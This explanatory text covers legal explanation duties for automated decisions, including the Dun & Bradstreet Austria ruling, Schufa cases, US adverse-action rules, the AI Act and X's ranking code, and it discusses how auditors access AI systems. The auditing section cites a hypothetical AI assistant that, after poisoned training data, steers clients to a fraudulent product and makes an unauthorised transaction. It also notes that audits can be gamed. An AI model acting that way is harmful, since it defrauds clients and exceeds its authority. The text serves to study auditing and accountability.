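In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the models and the questions. Lenders and courts deal with explanations of real decisions, often made by systems that their owners want to keep secret. The relevant laws rarely use the terms inspectability, interpretability and faithfulness, but some of their requirements correspond closely to these properties.

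### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK wanted to know how D&B had assessed her, and the dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

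CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that gives people a right to this information when a significant decision about them is fully automated. D&B had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything more. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that D&B's explanation did not enable CK to understand how it had arrived at her score.

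D&B gave her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK went to court herself. This second court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed at least four things:

- the personal data that D&B had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value, such as a range of ages

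The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after it calculated CK's. CK could then have recalculated her own score and checked whether the formula fitted other people's.

There was good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent CK, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. Even a clear explanation of the good score could not be faithful to the refusal.

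The Austrian court asked the EU court what the law required. The EU court held that D&B had to explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse D&B from explaining it. If the real assessment differed from D&B's description, D&B also had to explain the difference.

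A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever access would reveal a trade secret.

| What the EU court required | Property |
|---|---|
| An account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" | Faithfulness |
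| A concise explanation in plain language, instead of a bare formula or a list of every step | Interpretability for the customer |
| Disclosure of disputed trade secrets to a court or authority | Inspectability for that court or authority, but not necessarily for the customer |

The EU court held that disclosing the formula is insufficient by itself and not always necessary, but it did not forbid disclosure. A company could give a customer both the formula and a plain explanation. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, goes further than the judgment when it concludes that companies "should not" disclose the algorithm.

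### What the judgment left open

The EU court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from the Swiss legal commentary cdbf.ch, describes this as a good method. Such statements are behaviourally faithful, and a company can produce them for any model by running it again with different data, even if nobody understands the model's steps. The words "procedure and principles actually applied" seem to require something closer to mechanistic faithfulness, and the court did not explain how that fits with its suggestion. It also did not specify how many alternatives a company has to mention. The lender in the first section could truthfully have named any of three changes that would have reversed its decision.

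The EU court did not clearly give CK the means to check an explanation either. The Austrian court had asked whether the information had to be detailed enough for her to establish that the decision was really based on that information. The EU court replied that she could check her personal data under another part of the same article, and it left courts and authorities to examine secret material. A customer is therefore owed a faithful explanation but may have to rely on a court or authority to check whether it is faithful.

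The largest gap concerns models that nobody can summarise. Data Protection Report notes that even the developers of such a model may not fully understand how it reaches a decision, and that explanations of single decisions may be expensive and still only approximate. Since complexity is no excuse for failing to explain a decision, one possible conclusion is that companies are not allowed to use these models for decisions of this kind. Another is that an approximate explanation is enough, in which case courts will have to decide how accurate it must be.

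The judgment did not end CK's own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out.

### Later rulings in Austria and Germany

Since then, courts in both countries have argued mainly about who is owed an explanation, and less about what it must contain. In June 2026 Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on the case of a man whose credit rating a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain its logic, and a lower court had upheld the order because such ratings can decide whether customers may pay by instalments. The supreme court set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about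 this man based on the rating, and the possibility of one was not enough.

On the same day, the court held that the general statistics an agency feeds into its formula are not in themselves personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. People therefore cannot demand these statistics by asking for their own data, even though the statistics may have influenced their scores.

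German courts have disagreed about how much Schufa, the country's best-known credit agency, must explain about its scores. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that an administrative court in Wiesbaden required an explanation of the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%. An appeal court in Dresden also ruled for consumers. But Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) reports that the appeal court in Stuttgart cited the D&B case as a reason to refuse disclosure of the weights. The Stuttgart court also held that Schufa only produces a score, and that the company receiving it makes the decision.

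Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four of the Dresden cases on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Schufa had sent the claimants tables of their scores, with the types of data it had used and the risk of default associated with each. The claimants wanted to know how the calculation worked. The federal court set the Dresden judgments aside and held that people can demand an explanation of the calculation only after a score has contributed to a decision against them.

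It also made that link much easier to prove. According to *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026), consumers need only show that a company received their score and turned them down at about the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive. If the claimants pass this test, Schufa's tables will not have been enough, but the Dresden court must still decide what else the agency has to disclose.

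In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) objects to the first part of the ruling and argues that citizens should be able to examine a scoring system before it excludes them from a loan or a flat. The objection is reasonable, because someone who learns about a misleading factor only after a refusal has already lost the flat. But the ruling does not prevent regulators from inspecting the system earlier, and they are better placed than individual consumers to find a fault that affects everyone.

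### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary on the rules requires faithfulness, in that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. It also takes interpretability into account by advising that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

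The commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender may compare the points an applicant received for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose that an applicant scored as follows:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 28 |
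| Income | 15 | 18 | 26 |
| Time at present address | 5 | 10 | 7 |

The applicant lost the most points on payment history (10) compared with people who just passed, but on income (11) compared with all applicants. Both results are arithmetically correct and differ because of the baseline, as happens with SHAP. A lender that gave only one reason could therefore truthfully name either factor. The lender also need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may accurately list "length of residence" without telling the applicant what to change.

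US officials have been more direct than the EU court about complex models. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular is only an interpretation, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

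### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates special duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as a system's accuracy and limitations. The article requires them to give this information to deployers, such as banks, but not to the banks' customers.

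Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides this right. The GDPR right covers fully automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when an official makes the final decision with a system's help. Article 86 does not explicitly require the explanation to describe what was "actually applied". Courts may add that requirement, and cdbf.ch suggests that the D&B judgment could guide them.

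Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main requirements for uses such as credit scoring, including Article 13, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter of the Act but depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether it will apply before that date. There is no evidence yet on whether either article improves explanations.

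### X's published recommendation code

The social network Twitter, now X, published much of the code that selects posts for its main feed in March 2023. For each request, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then estimated the probability that the user would respond to each post in ten different ways, and the system combined the estimates:

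score = sum of (weight × estimated probability)

The company also published the weights. A like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5, a reply that the post's author then responded to for 75, and a report for −369. A 10% chance of a like would add 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to a post's score, while a 1% chance of a reply would add 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.135. Outsiders could learn from this that the company ranked posts by predicted reactions and valued replies far more than likes.

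People who read the code Twitter released could not calculate the score of any real post. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) that the release left out the neural network's trained parameters and training data. Nobody outside the company could tell why the network expected one post to attract replies and another to be ignored. Outsiders also could not confirm that the company was running the published code.

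X published a new version of its ranking code in January 2026. The ranking now relied mainly on a transformer, and the company said it had removed every hand-designed feature. The code listed the reactions that the transformer predicted but not the numerical weights given to them. Readers could therefore learn less about the ranking from the new code than from the old, partly because the company withheld more and partly because a trained model had replaced rules that people could read.

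Researchers learned more about the feed's effects without the code. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. They found strong evidence that the algorithm showed users more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. This may be because hostile posts attract replies, which the published weights reward, but confirming that explanation would require the trained network.

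### Access for auditors

An auditor can learn a lot from a system's outputs, but some questions require more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With *black-box* access, auditors can only submit inputs and read the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds limited internal information, such as some activations. With *white-box* access, auditors can examine all the parameters and activations and train the model further. Auditors may also receive *outside-the-box* information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

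Testing outputs is insufficient partly because there are too many possible inputs. A model with only 30 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰ possible inputs, about 1.07 billion, so an auditor who tried a million would cover less than 0.1%. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows these in advance can correct the outputs for them without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues add that common black-box explanations often fail to identify which parts of an input caused an output, and that a dishonest developer can manipulate these explanations.

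White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently by calculating which small change to an input would do most to produce a bad output. They can also retrain a model briefly to see whether harmful abilities return. The case for using white-box access to rule out a problem is weaker. To test whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics, Casper and colleagues propose checking whether a classifier can distinguish conservative from liberal users using the model's activations. If it cannot, they regard this as stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of harmless answers. But another classifier might succeed where the first failed, and the work on attribution graphs shows that researchers still cannot explain much of what happens inside a large model.

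Developers worry that auditors might leak their models. The paper proposes letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's computers without letting them copy the parameters. Alternatively, auditors could work at a secure site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do when they visit nuclear facilities. Secrecy is therefore a reason to control access, but not to limit auditors to testing outputs. The EU court reached a similar compromise by sending trade secrets to judges and authorities.

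Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, apply the same distinction to investigations after something has gone wrong. They imagine an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
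| The model's developer | Parameters and training data | Someone had planted harmful examples in the training data | High |
| The advice firm | Logs, prompts and stored documents | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself | Medium |
| The regulator | Outputs, and whatever the others provide | The behaviour was systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

The paper's confidence levels are judgements about an invented case, not measurements, but the case shows how each party's access limits the conclusions it can defend. By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model, so new tests may not apply to the system that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable record that links each output to the exact version and settings that produced it.

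The evidence that is easiest to lose is different from the evidence that is hardest to obtain. Activations may disappear as soon as a request ends, unless someone has arranged to record them. Parameters and training data last much longer and are often the best evidence of what caused a harm, but they usually stay with the developer, while the firm using the system or its clients are the first to notice the harm. Inspectability can therefore depend on records that someone decided to keep before the incident. The AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, but negotiators agreed to postpone this and other duties.

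### Whether validation can replace explanation

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear and that people mostly want it as a means to other ends, such as justified confidence in a system's outputs or protection against discrimination. They can often achieve these ends more directly. A hospital can check whether a system detects tumours by comparing its answers with biopsies, and a regulator can check whether a lender refuses one group more often by counting refusals.

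Medicine supports this view. Alex John London notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Validation can also be precise. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, its error rate on cases of that kind is very probably below 0.1%, since a system with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of making none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). No explanation discussed so far supports such an exact claim about reliability.

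The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones and that someone knows the right answers. The first assumption failed for the chest X-ray networks described earlier when they were moved to new hospitals. The second is a problem for lenders, because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Validation is also of little use to someone who wants to contest one decision. Suppose a lender correctly refuses 98% of the 10,000 people it turns down. The other 200 should have received a loan, but the 98% figure does not help any of them show that they were wrongly refused. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to represent their own interests, both when they plan for a decision and when they challenge it. The EU court reasoned similarly in the D&B case, holding that people could not properly contest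 a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

Krishnan's argument is persuasive about approving a system for general use, but much less so about appeals. A defender of the argument could answer that people who appeal need a fresh assessment by a human more than an explanation, and a fresh assessment would correct some mistakes. But an applicant who does not know that the lender's file lists two missed payments cannot tell the new assessor that one of them belongs to someone else.

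### Which purposes need which properties

| Purpose | Inspectability | Interpretability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing a decision | Applicants need to see their own data, and a court may need to see the rest | Essential for the applicant | Essential for the factors that decided the case; behavioural faithfulness may be enough |
| Debugging | Essential for the engineer | Needed for the parts under repair | Mechanistic faithfulness, because a repair changes the internal steps |
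| Auditing | Depends on the question: outputs can reveal unequal refusal rates, but hidden abilities may require white-box access | Needed for the auditor, not the public | Essential for any explanation used as evidence |
| Deciding whether to trust a system | Often unnecessary if independent tests are good | Helpful, but does not replace tests | Essential if an explanation is a reason for the trust |

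No purpose requires giving every person an explanation with all three properties. An applicant can appeal with a short explanation that a court has checked, while an engineer can repair a model using diagrams the applicant would not understand. A single legal duty of "transparency" can hide these differences, and a company might try to satisfy it by publishing code that helps neither the applicant nor the engineer.

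### Limits of evidence from cases

Legal cases are a poor guide to how often explanations fail. Only people with unusual persistence or support take a dispute over a 10-euro contract to the EU's highest court, and more than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the EU court's ruling. Customers who are satisfied, or who believe a false explanation, have no reason to sue. Courts also decide what companies owe people rather than measure what people understand. No judge in the D&B case tested whether customers could follow one kind of explanation better than another.

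The credit scores in these cases are also much simpler than language models. The court's expert in the D&B case could ask for a formula and a value for each factor, but no comparable list would explain a language model's assessment of an application. X's feed is closer in complexity, but it is only one system, and the company chose what to publish. These cases show that systems in ordinary commercial use can have some of the three properties without the others, and that judges have begun to treat the properties differently. They leave open whether a company could ever meet the "actually applied" standard if nobody can summarise its model.
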